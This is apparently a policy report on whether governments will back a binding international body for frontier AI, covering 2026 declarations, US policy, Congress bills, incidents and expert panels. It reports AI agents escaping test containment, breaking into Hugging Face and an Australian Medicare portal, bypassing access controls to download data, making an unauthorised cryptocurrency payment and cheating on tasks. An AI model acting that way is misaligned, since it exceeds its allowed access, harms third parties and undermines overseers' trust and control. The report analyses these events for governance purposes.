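Besides the unfinished agreement, the shock led governments to adopt more modest changes to the WHO's existing health regulations in 2024. But the opportunity may be closing. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who now co-chairs the talks, warned in September that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start (Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026)). Covid-19 is strong evidence that even an enormous shock cannot settle a dispute over who pays.

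### Did companies want the rules?

A rival explanation is that informal bodies harden because large firms push for it. A company that faces strict rules at home wants its foreign competitors to face them too, so it lobbies its government for an international standard. In the 1980s, American banks and CFC producers both worried about foreign competitors that faced looser rules.

The timing suggests that firms were responding to governments. Both industries spoke up once regulation at home had become likely, and both would probably have been content with no new rules anywhere. Companies seem to have helped turn a domestic law into an international campaign, but they rarely started one.

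The same wish for equal treatment can also weaken a standard, since equally weak rules would satisfy it too. The European and British delays to the final Basel III rules show this. Whether the pressure strengthens or weakens a standard depends largely on what the biggest market does first.

Companies matter less in other cases. Industry's main effect on nuclear safeguards was to limit what inspectors could see. In the pandemic talks, the head of the drug makers' international federation has praised the open sharing of January 2020, which placed no obligations on the federation's members.

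### Were the hardened rules just easier to check?

Another possibility is that governments accept strict rules when they can verify compliance, regardless of who is pushing for the rules. Few factories made CFCs, an outsider can calculate a bank's capital ratio, and enriched uranium leaves particles on the walls of the plant. Governments have reason to avoid agreements that their rivals could secretly break.

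Reactor safety is a problem for this view, because power stations are large, few and impossible to hide, yet safety inspections are still voluntary. Carbon dioxide is another. A country's fuel statistics give a fairly good idea of its emissions from energy, yet governments gave up binding targets. Money laundering is very hard to measure, but the rules against it became some of the most exact of all.

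For many years the FATF avoided this difficulty by checking countries' laws more than their results, much as the IAEA long concentrated on the nuclear material that countries had declared.

Verification was also partly a result of hardening. The IAEA developed many of its methods for finding hidden sites more than twenty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty made inspections compulsory. Ease of checking explains a good deal about which promises governments wrote down, but much less about when they became willing to make them or why power stations were left out.

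## Government backing for an international AI body, 2023 to 2026

The United States, the usual sponsor in the historical cases, also backed the first international efforts on AI, as long as they were voluntary. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, it signed a declaration with China, 26 other countries and the European Union that the most capable models could do serious harm. The G7 had started its own talks, the Hiroshima process, that May and published a voluntary code of conduct for developers in October. In 2024 nine countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes (public bodies that test models). American officials hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November.

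American policy changed soon after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. That month he revoked an order by President Biden that had made developers share safety test results with the government. At a summit in Paris that February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. In September an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

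The White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". A government that expects to set the standards alone has little reason to negotiate them, but it may later want other countries to follow them. American sponsorship of banking and money-laundering rules began this way.

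### Two statements without the United States

At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted an international forum for testing models. Canada supported the coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

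Financial officials were worried too. On 31 August Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, warned the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the speech as a warning about the world's financial system.

Three weeks later, after several incidents in which AI systems had broken into real computer networks, a group of governments acted without the United States. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission as signatories. The version the Dutch government published the next day listed 21 countries. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model,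 with enough access for independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore signed. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. Most of the world's frontier models therefore came from countries outside the group.

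On 9 November a smaller group of nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a longer text in Paris, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed in September, signed this one, but Germany and the European Commission did not. At least 24 countries have now signed one text or the other.

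The signatories in Paris agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is unusually broad because earlier commitments mostly covered models that companies were about to sell.

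The Paris text is soft, however, by the measures used for other bodies. It isn't a treaty, so obligation is low. It leaves the safety standards to national authorities, some of which have not written any. On incident reports, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet delegated anything.

### What the White House did instead

Trump argued at the UN General Assembly in late September for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, took a different position.

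Within days, though, Trump had made two agreements about AI safety, the first with China. After a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments said on 26 September that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details. Such a channel can stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, because each side can ask the other what happened, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

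On 29 September Trump announced the second agreement, an accord with the heads of American AI companies that included internal and external reviews of the technology, as reported in Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It was nonbinding, but on 3 December the president's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to hire outside auditors and say how they will adopt internal controls, partly to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An independent committee of each company's board should then meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance (White House statement, reported in RYT9's *รัฐบาลทรัมป์ถกบิ๊กเทค ขีดเส้นคุมเข้มความปลอดภัย AI*, 2026).

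Neither agreement led Trump to accept international rules. When he met Xi in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

American officials finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Foreign regulators cannot copy a standard they have not seen, so an unpublished framework does little to help the United States sponsor an international body, even if it works well at home.

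### Britain's compact and Canada's board

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, first offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI deal in September, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave the plan a name and some content. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

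- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham told a committee of MPs that the experts might work inside the AI companies. He said he had acted because Britain's AI Security Institute had warned in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and because people at the companies had told him that intervention was needed. Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes the transcript. The institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, where Britain takes over the presidency. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office,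 *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

The draft standards matter more than the guardrails. If a serious AI accident happens in 2027, governments could adapt a published British draft within months, as they did with existing texts after Chernobyl and the attacks of 2001. Without an accident, adoption by the G20 is more doubtful, because the group works by consensus and includes both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a "coalition of the willing" facing American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

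Britain wants an international agreement on AI before it passes its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is awkward because Britain has no rules of its own for other countries to match, and its companies can't complain that foreign competitors face looser ones. On bank capital and money laundering, the United States legislated at home first and then pushed other countries to match its rules.

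Canada's idea is a technology stability board, a name that recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired for seven years. Carney raised AI with Xi Jinping on 17 November, but Canada's account of the meeting mentions no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). The next day he urged Asia-Pacific leaders to coordinate their oversight of AI and called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

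The Financial Stability Board is an attractive model for Canada because governments created it in months and without a treaty. But that speed depended on circumstances that don't exist for AI. A smaller forum with staff already existed, a crash had just cost the American government a fortune, and every member had a financial regulator at home that could turn a shared standard into law. A technology board could publish a yearly list of the most dangerous AI developers, as the financial board does with banks. The bank list has force because national regulators act on it, but the United States has no federal regulator that could do the same with a list of AI companies.

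### Markets, chips, money and models

Persuasion has not worked on the White House so far, so it matters what pressure each possible sponsor could apply.

| | Market access | Chips | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Large and rich | Controls exports of the best AI chips | Could fund a body, as it does the IAEA | Home of the leading developers |
| China | Large, but closed to the leading American models | Short of advanced chips, strong in rare earths | Could pay for training and equipment in poorer countries | Strong open-weight models, which anyone can download |
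| EU and middle powers | EU can fine developers that sell there | Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese materials | British and European testing budgets | A few developers, such as Mistral and Cohere |

The United States could sponsor an international AI body almost alone, for instance by making outside testing a condition of buying advanced chips. President Trump has been willing to trade chip access, but for money rather than safety rules. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

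China offers the main alternative to American leadership. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Chinese officials have presented it largely as a way to help developing countries share in the technology. This could attract many members, and a body with money and members may become stronger later. But providing training and equipment does not in itself harden a body, because its members take on no new duties.

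China also has little leverage over the companies that matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing cannot threaten to shut them out of its market. Open-weight models win China goodwill abroad, but nobody can take a published model back from a user who breaks the rules. China's strongest leverage is probably its control over rare earths. In 2025 it cut supplies in response to American tariffs, and the two countries were still negotiating over shipments in September 2026. Beijing would have to give up something in the trade dispute to use the same threat for AI.

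The middle powers have more leverage than their lack of frontier models suggests. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the EU's AI Act. Developers can meet a European testing rule once and sell the same model everywhere, so the rule may affect models sold in countries that haven't adopted it.

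Companies can also stay out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its new models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. More importantly, control over a market gives little control over a model that a company never sells. Suppose the imaginary company earns $10 billion in the coalition's countries. It would willingly spend $200 million a year on tests to keep those sales. But if the coalition demanded that, for six months, it not use its strongest model to develop the next one, the company might lose its lead over its rivals, and it could decide that losing the $10 billion was better. Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself inside a laboratory, where this kind of pressure is weakest.

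Chipmaking would provide much stronger leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration. But ASML gets a key component from its own subsidiary in California, so Washington can restrict its exports too. The United States could retaliate in many other ways. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies.

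Coalitions without the United States have kept institutions going before. The EU saved the Kyoto Protocol, and the trade appeals arrangement of 2020 still works for its members. Neither constrained the United States, which stayed outside both. The trade arrangement is useful anyway because its members mostly want protection from each other. An AI coalition whose members mainly fear models built in California gets much less from an agreement that California's companies can ignore, unless those companies join voluntarily, as some did in Paris.

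### Congress, the states and the companies

Members of Congress have moved further than the president. On 4 December they had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI before them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

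The proposals differ in how much they demand. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also be the slowest to take effect, with most of its measures starting only after 18 months.

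A new American AI regulator could matter internationally even if the law creating it did not mention other countries. The Basel Committee worked because bank supervisors could deal directly with their foreign counterparts, without needing a legislature to ratify a treaty. British or Japanese officials who want to agree on common tests for AI currently have no American counterpart with the power to enforce them.

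But none of the proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. US states cannot make treaties, but their laws can complicate business enough that companies ask for a single national rule. Trump tried to stop state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025, though only Congress can clearly override them.

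The companies are divided. Officials from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the White House task force in December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Of these six, only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Paris Declaration. Google had not, although Hassabis had asked for international rules in June. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned Burnham, doubted that the companies would do what they said, because Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator wrote about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

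In the 1980s, banks and chemical firms called for international rules only after regulation at home had become likely. The AI companies also already faced state and European laws when they spoke up in Évian, though they may look more public-spirited. A coalition led by Washington would probably also write rules that suit American developers and burden their Chinese competitors. Even if the companies are acting out of self-interest, they may be right about the danger.

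### Would an American law lead to foreign ones?

If Congress regulated AI, Washington might start to want equal rules abroad. In 1983 Congress attached its demand for bank capital rules, at home and abroad, to money that the president wanted for the International Monetary Fund. Congress could likewise attach AI rules to something a reluctant president needs. Trump wants a single national policy in place of state laws, so Congress could override those laws in exchange for his accepting a binding federal standard. All three proposals leave stronger state laws in place, so their sponsors have not yet offered him that trade.

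A binding law would very likely produce the second step, complaints about foreign competitors. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and many are free. If American developers had to wait three months for approval while a Chinese rival released its model at once, they would want the rival to wait too. They might also use the comparison to argue against the law itself. Comparisons with foreign competitors have already delayed the last part of Basel III in Europe and Britain.

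The comparison with banks fits worst at the last step. A Japanese bank needed an American licence to do business in New York, and American officials could refuse to grant one. A developer in Hangzhou can publish a model on the internet, and a company in Brazil can download it without American permission. The United States could keep Chinese models out of its own market, but a developer that gives its models away would lose little. Chips would give American officials more leverage, as long as they offered more of them in return for tests instead of only threatening to withhold them.

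An international standard would also take a long time. More than four and a half years passed between the lending law of November 1983 and the approval of the capital accord in July 1988. If Congress passed something like the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of its measures would start in December 2028. An international standard would follow in early 2032 if it took about as long after the law's passage as the capital accord did. American officials could move faster by using British standards or the company audits as a draft, since much of the delay over bank capital came from disagreements about method.

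### Is a sponsor missing, or just late?

There is a strong argument that international governance of frontier AI has no sponsor. Trump rejected international rules in September and again in November. The United States has signed neither of the year's two main statements, and its voluntary accord with the companies covers only those that joined. China is promoting an organisation that would require little of its members. Britain and Canada are keen but have little means of pressuring others. Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, when no country was both able and willing to lead, fits the AI diplomacy of 2026 well.

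There is also a case that the United States may yet back an international body. The White House has moved fast. In late September Trump wanted to leave AI alone, and about ten weeks later his officials were setting dates for outside audits. The United States was also late to back the World Trade Organization and the ozone fund. The six companies in the accord sell their models around the world. If their auditors settle on common methods, other governments will have a tested American standard to adopt, much as they once copied American money-laundering rules.

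The US channel with China could instead lead to an agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, criminals and smaller rivals. Washington and Beijing may find that they share this interest, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons when they sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such an agreement would have great-power backing, but it might not constrain the largest developers, which are the companies the middle powers most want to control.

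For now, there is more evidence against sponsorship than for it. The White House has started to care about safety at home and about avoiding accidents with China, but neither requires an international body. A much clearer sign of sponsorship would be American officials demanding that foreign developers pass the same audits as the six companies, since a similar demand in January 1987 ended the deadlock over bank capital.

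## AI incidents as possible triggers, 2023 to 2026

People who want a strong international AI body sometimes ask whether AI has had a failure like the 1974 collapse of the German bank Herstatt, which brought supervisors together. That is a low standard, because the collapse led only to a committee without powers. Governments created something similar for AI, a network of national testing institutes, before any AI system had caused comparable losses. It is harder to say whether an incident has made binding rules more likely.

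Five properties seem to have helped earlier shocks to harden rules:

- harm that ordinary people can see
- harm that crosses borders
- a cause that most governments agree on
- a fix that rules could supply
- a cost to the dominant power, which in AI is the United States

Two nuclear accidents show why it matters whether harm crosses borders. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, very little radiation escaped. The United States reformed its own regulation, but no treaty followed. Chernobyl's fallout reached much of Europe, and governments agreed within months on a duty to warn neighbouring countries. Harm to the dominant power probably matters most when the rules are burdensome, since the 2008 crash, which hit the United States, led to much stricter standards than the Asian crisis of 1997. But even a shock with most of these properties can fail to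 produce new rules if the fix is expensive for the countries that would have to sponsor it, as the talks on sharing vaccines after Covid-19 show.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened and insulted some of its users, and Microsoft soon restricted it. The forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that such patches fix nothing fundamental and turn each near miss into a joke that nobody can cite as a warning.

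By 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, were getting into other organisations' systems. In July an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The FBI declined to comment, and others asked OpenAI for more details (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). A month later OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

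Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one case, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

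The broad causes are fairly clear because OpenAI keeps records of what its agents do. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers several problems, including agents that cheated to score well and difficult tasks that offered no safe way out. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that earlier training had rewarded cheating.

Rules could deal with some of this, for example by requiring developers to cut off internet access during tests. OpenAI says it has already done so and now monitors all such training and testing. Quick fixes improve safety but leave lawmakers with less to demand. The private rescue of a failing hedge fund in 1998 had a similar effect on banking rules.

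### The Medicare portal and the case for a duty to warn

An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor.

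The delay exposed the lack of any treaty requiring a country to warn another when an AI system developed on its territory breaks into the other's computers. Governments accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents without a great-power sponsor, because it required little of them. A duty to warn is therefore probably the easiest binding rule for governments to adopt in response to the incidents so far.

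A deadline for warnings would not be enough. If a treaty had required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, the report on the cryptocurrency payment would still have arrived in September, because OpenAI did not know about the payment before then. The treaty would also have to require monitoring good enough to detect incidents and give outsiders some way to check that monitoring. Governments have found that kind of rule much harder to accept.

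### Cyberattacks since September

On 22 September, when Martin described the summer's tests, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In December NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation.

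These attacks cross borders and do real damage, but no single rule is the obvious response. The NCSC says the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, and that AI makes their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A minister could conclude that developers should restrict their models, that companies should update their software, or that police should catch more hackers. Many attackers also use cheap open models, which no developer can withdraw.

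The closest precedent may be WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, credits it with strengthening national cyber agencies and clarifying what states consider unacceptable, effects that fall far short of a treaty with inspections or penalties.

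People may also get used to the attacks. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two attacks that came before capable AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The comparison suggests that the attention an attack gets depends more on how much it disrupts daily life than on its technical sophistication, though it probably also mattered that the drivers were American.

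### The November outages

Technical failures repeatedly disrupted daily life in the United States in mid-November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on 11 November. On 13 November a network fault stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. A software bug then delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and on 17 November Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought the failures were probably unconnected, but they still spread fears about AI.

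*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that officials and the companies found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The NSA's outage was indirectly connected to AI, which had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The director of national intelligence blamed the outage on work to patch those flaws. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but it was not clear who they were.

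Governments could easily have reacted to the wrong problem. Ministers who had announced limits on AI agents that week would soon have had to admit that agents had not caused the outages. The LessWrong post argues that a warning shot only has to look as if AI caused it. That may be true of the first headlines, but rules have to last, and opponents can easily attack a rule based on a mistake. Negotiators on the ozone layer also acted before anyone had proved the cause, but later evidence supported them.

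| | Visible harm | Harm across borders | Agreed cause | Fix that rules could supply | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and OpenAI's other cases | Small | In some cases | Mostly | Partly | Small |
| Medicare portal | Minor | Yes | Yes | Yes, for late warnings | Almost none |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Real, but scattered | Yes | Partly | Partly, since open models are hard to control | Unclear |
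| November outages | Large | Yes | Ordinary faults, with one indirect link to AI | None specific to AI | Large |

None of these incidents has all five properties. The outages did the most visible harm but were not AI attacks, while the Medicare breach had a clear cause and did hardly any harm.

### What companies and governments did next

OpenAI acted first. It published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August and six case reports under a new disclosure framework in mid-September, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It also said it was working with dozens of regulators on the framework, SiliconANGLE reported. These steps were voluntary, so OpenAI could reverse them.

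Australia turned to national law. It ordered a review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The government may also make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected start of the new laws. Some details are still open, including compulsory reporting deadlines, which the review asked the government only to "consider", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

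International action was weaker. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reported that Albanese used the Medicare breach to call for global safeguards. Australia also joined the September call for mandatory testing, and the United States and China agreed on their channel for incidents the same month. Neither the call nor the channel created a binding rule. By early December, almost as much time had passed since the Hugging Face breach as governments took to adopt two conventions after Chernobyl.

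Australia may now want other countries to adopt the same rules, but it is a small market for AI developers, so it would probably need the European Union or the United States to apply similar pressure.

### Public concern

The public was worried about AI well before 2026. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from 2023 in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. About 60 percent supported a six-month pause in development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity.

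These polls are too old to show how the incidents of 2026 affected opinion. Widespread concern in the year of the polls was not enough to produce binding international rules. Governments responded with a voluntary declaration and new testing institutes. The paper says that concern does not always change policy, but it cites the institutes as evidence that fear of losing control of AI influences governments.

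Politicians can answer a general worry with a speech, so an AI incident might do most to strengthen international bodies by giving legislators something specific to vote on, as the request for IMF money did in 1983.

### Would a limited disaster help?

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026, before most of these incidents, that rapid progress on global rules might be possible only after a crisis. A crisis can speed up decisions and weaken vetoes, but only for a while. They think the result depends on how leaders describe the event, whose authority to respond is accepted, whether institutions can carry out the decisions, and whether the main players' interests align. They therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance and giving AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency.

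*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) goes further, arguing that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and cites the world wars that preceded the League of Nations and the United Nations. This claim is too strong as a general rule about how institutions harden, since binding trade rulings and compulsory nuclear inspections both came about without an obvious shock.

A crisis could also lead to secrecy. Companies have reason to hide incidents that might bring stricter regulation, and governments may prefer to keep the details secret. Australia has not released its full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. OpenAI's disclosures are evidence against this worry, but nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents remain unpublished.

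Another danger is that the shock speeds up competition. The essay *Warning shots* uses Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as an example of an event that changes institutions. Sputnik changed American institutions largely by making the United States spend more on its race with the Soviet Union.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect something similar in AI. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Whoever wins has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster instead of getting the prize, in which case each developer would lose 1,000.

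| | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average result for the winner | 90 − 100 = −10 | 90 − 500 = −410 |
| Average result for the loser | −100 | −500 |
| Advantage of winning | 90 | 90 |

A warning shot that convinces both developers that a disaster would do 5,000 units of harm makes the race look much worse, but winning is still 90 units better than losing, so neither has a reason to slow down alone. If a developer believes that its rival's system has a 20 percent chance of disaster and its own only 10 percent, the warning shot raises the advantage of winning from 190 to 590 units and makes that developer race harder.

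On the same numbers, a warning shot could also help a treaty. Two evenly matched developers can each expect −55 from the race before the warning and −455 after it, whereas both would get 0 if neither built the system. The warning therefore makes an enforceable agreement to stop about eight times as valuable to each developer, even though it makes stopping alone no more attractive. The paper concedes that a severe enough shock could lead governments to make developers liable for disasters, which would change the developers' incentives.

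The warning might also come too late. The LessWrong post, which supports a halt to frontier development, points out that a pandemic started with AI's help could occupy governments while AI development continued, and that investigators might never establish AI's role. After a cyberattack, governments might buy more AI for defence. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, adds that people are not prepared to make full use of such events.

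Another essay called *Warning shots* is more hopeful. It argues that in other fields politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting, but that a single AI incident could kill everyone, possibly with no smaller incident before it. Politicians who understand this have a reason to act early, and minor incidents such as the Hugging Face breach may be enough to persuade them. So far such incidents have helped to produce declarations and Australia's plans for a law.

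Banking regulators had time to learn from their mistakes and revised their rules after several failures. Governments could not do the same with AI rules if they could not recover from the first major disaster.

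## Expert bodies and secretariats for AI, 2023 to 2026

Experts, usually working as officials of national governments, wrote most of the rules that other international bodies adopted. Similarly, the people who test frontier AI models for governments work for national agencies or the European Union, while the international AI bodies with the widest membership give advice and hold meetings.

| Body | Type | What it may do | Staff and money | Access to unreleased models |
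|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Panel of outside experts | Report once a year, without prescribing policy | 40 members; donations of unpublished size | None |
| The panel's support staff | International secretariat | Administration, and help with substance if the panel asks | Existing UN budgets | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Panel of outside experts | Summarise research for governments | About 100 experts; Britain's institute provides the secretariat | None of its own |
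| OECD | International secretariat | Draft principles and definitions, track incidents | Members' dues and donations | None |
| EU AI Office | Regulator within the European Commission | Enforce EU rules on general-purpose models | About 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand access once a model is on the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute | National agency | Test models, do research | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million in 2025/26 | Yes, if developers agree |
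| US center for AI standards (CAISSI) | National agency | Test models, develop standards | Very small | Yes, if developers agree |
| Network of institutes | Group of public agencies | Agree on test methods | Britain coordinates | None of its own |

### Who advises and who tests

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel to civilian uses of AI. The resolution also sets up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss the panel's report. In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the 40 proposed members and lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

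The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Inter Press Service, the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, stressed that the report made no policy recommendations.

Governments deliberately gave UN staff a small role in the UN's AI panel. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who has negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that UN agencies had fought over mandates and lobbied governments to take positions that would strengthen the agencies themselves. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to handle only administration and logistics, and were unwilling to give that job to the UN's digital technology office alone.

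But the head of that office, Amandeep Gill, now coordinates the panel's staff, who come from his office and two other UN agencies. The United Nations lists "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" among their duties. This gives knowledgeable staff a small chance to influence the panel's work, though they do not direct its scientific work.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, and they too avoid recommending policy. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the UN panel concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, as some of its most prominent members do in their own research. They want the panel to explain how it chose its topics. Their complaint also suggests that a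 small network of experts can shape what governments worry about without any power to make rules, much as Haas described.

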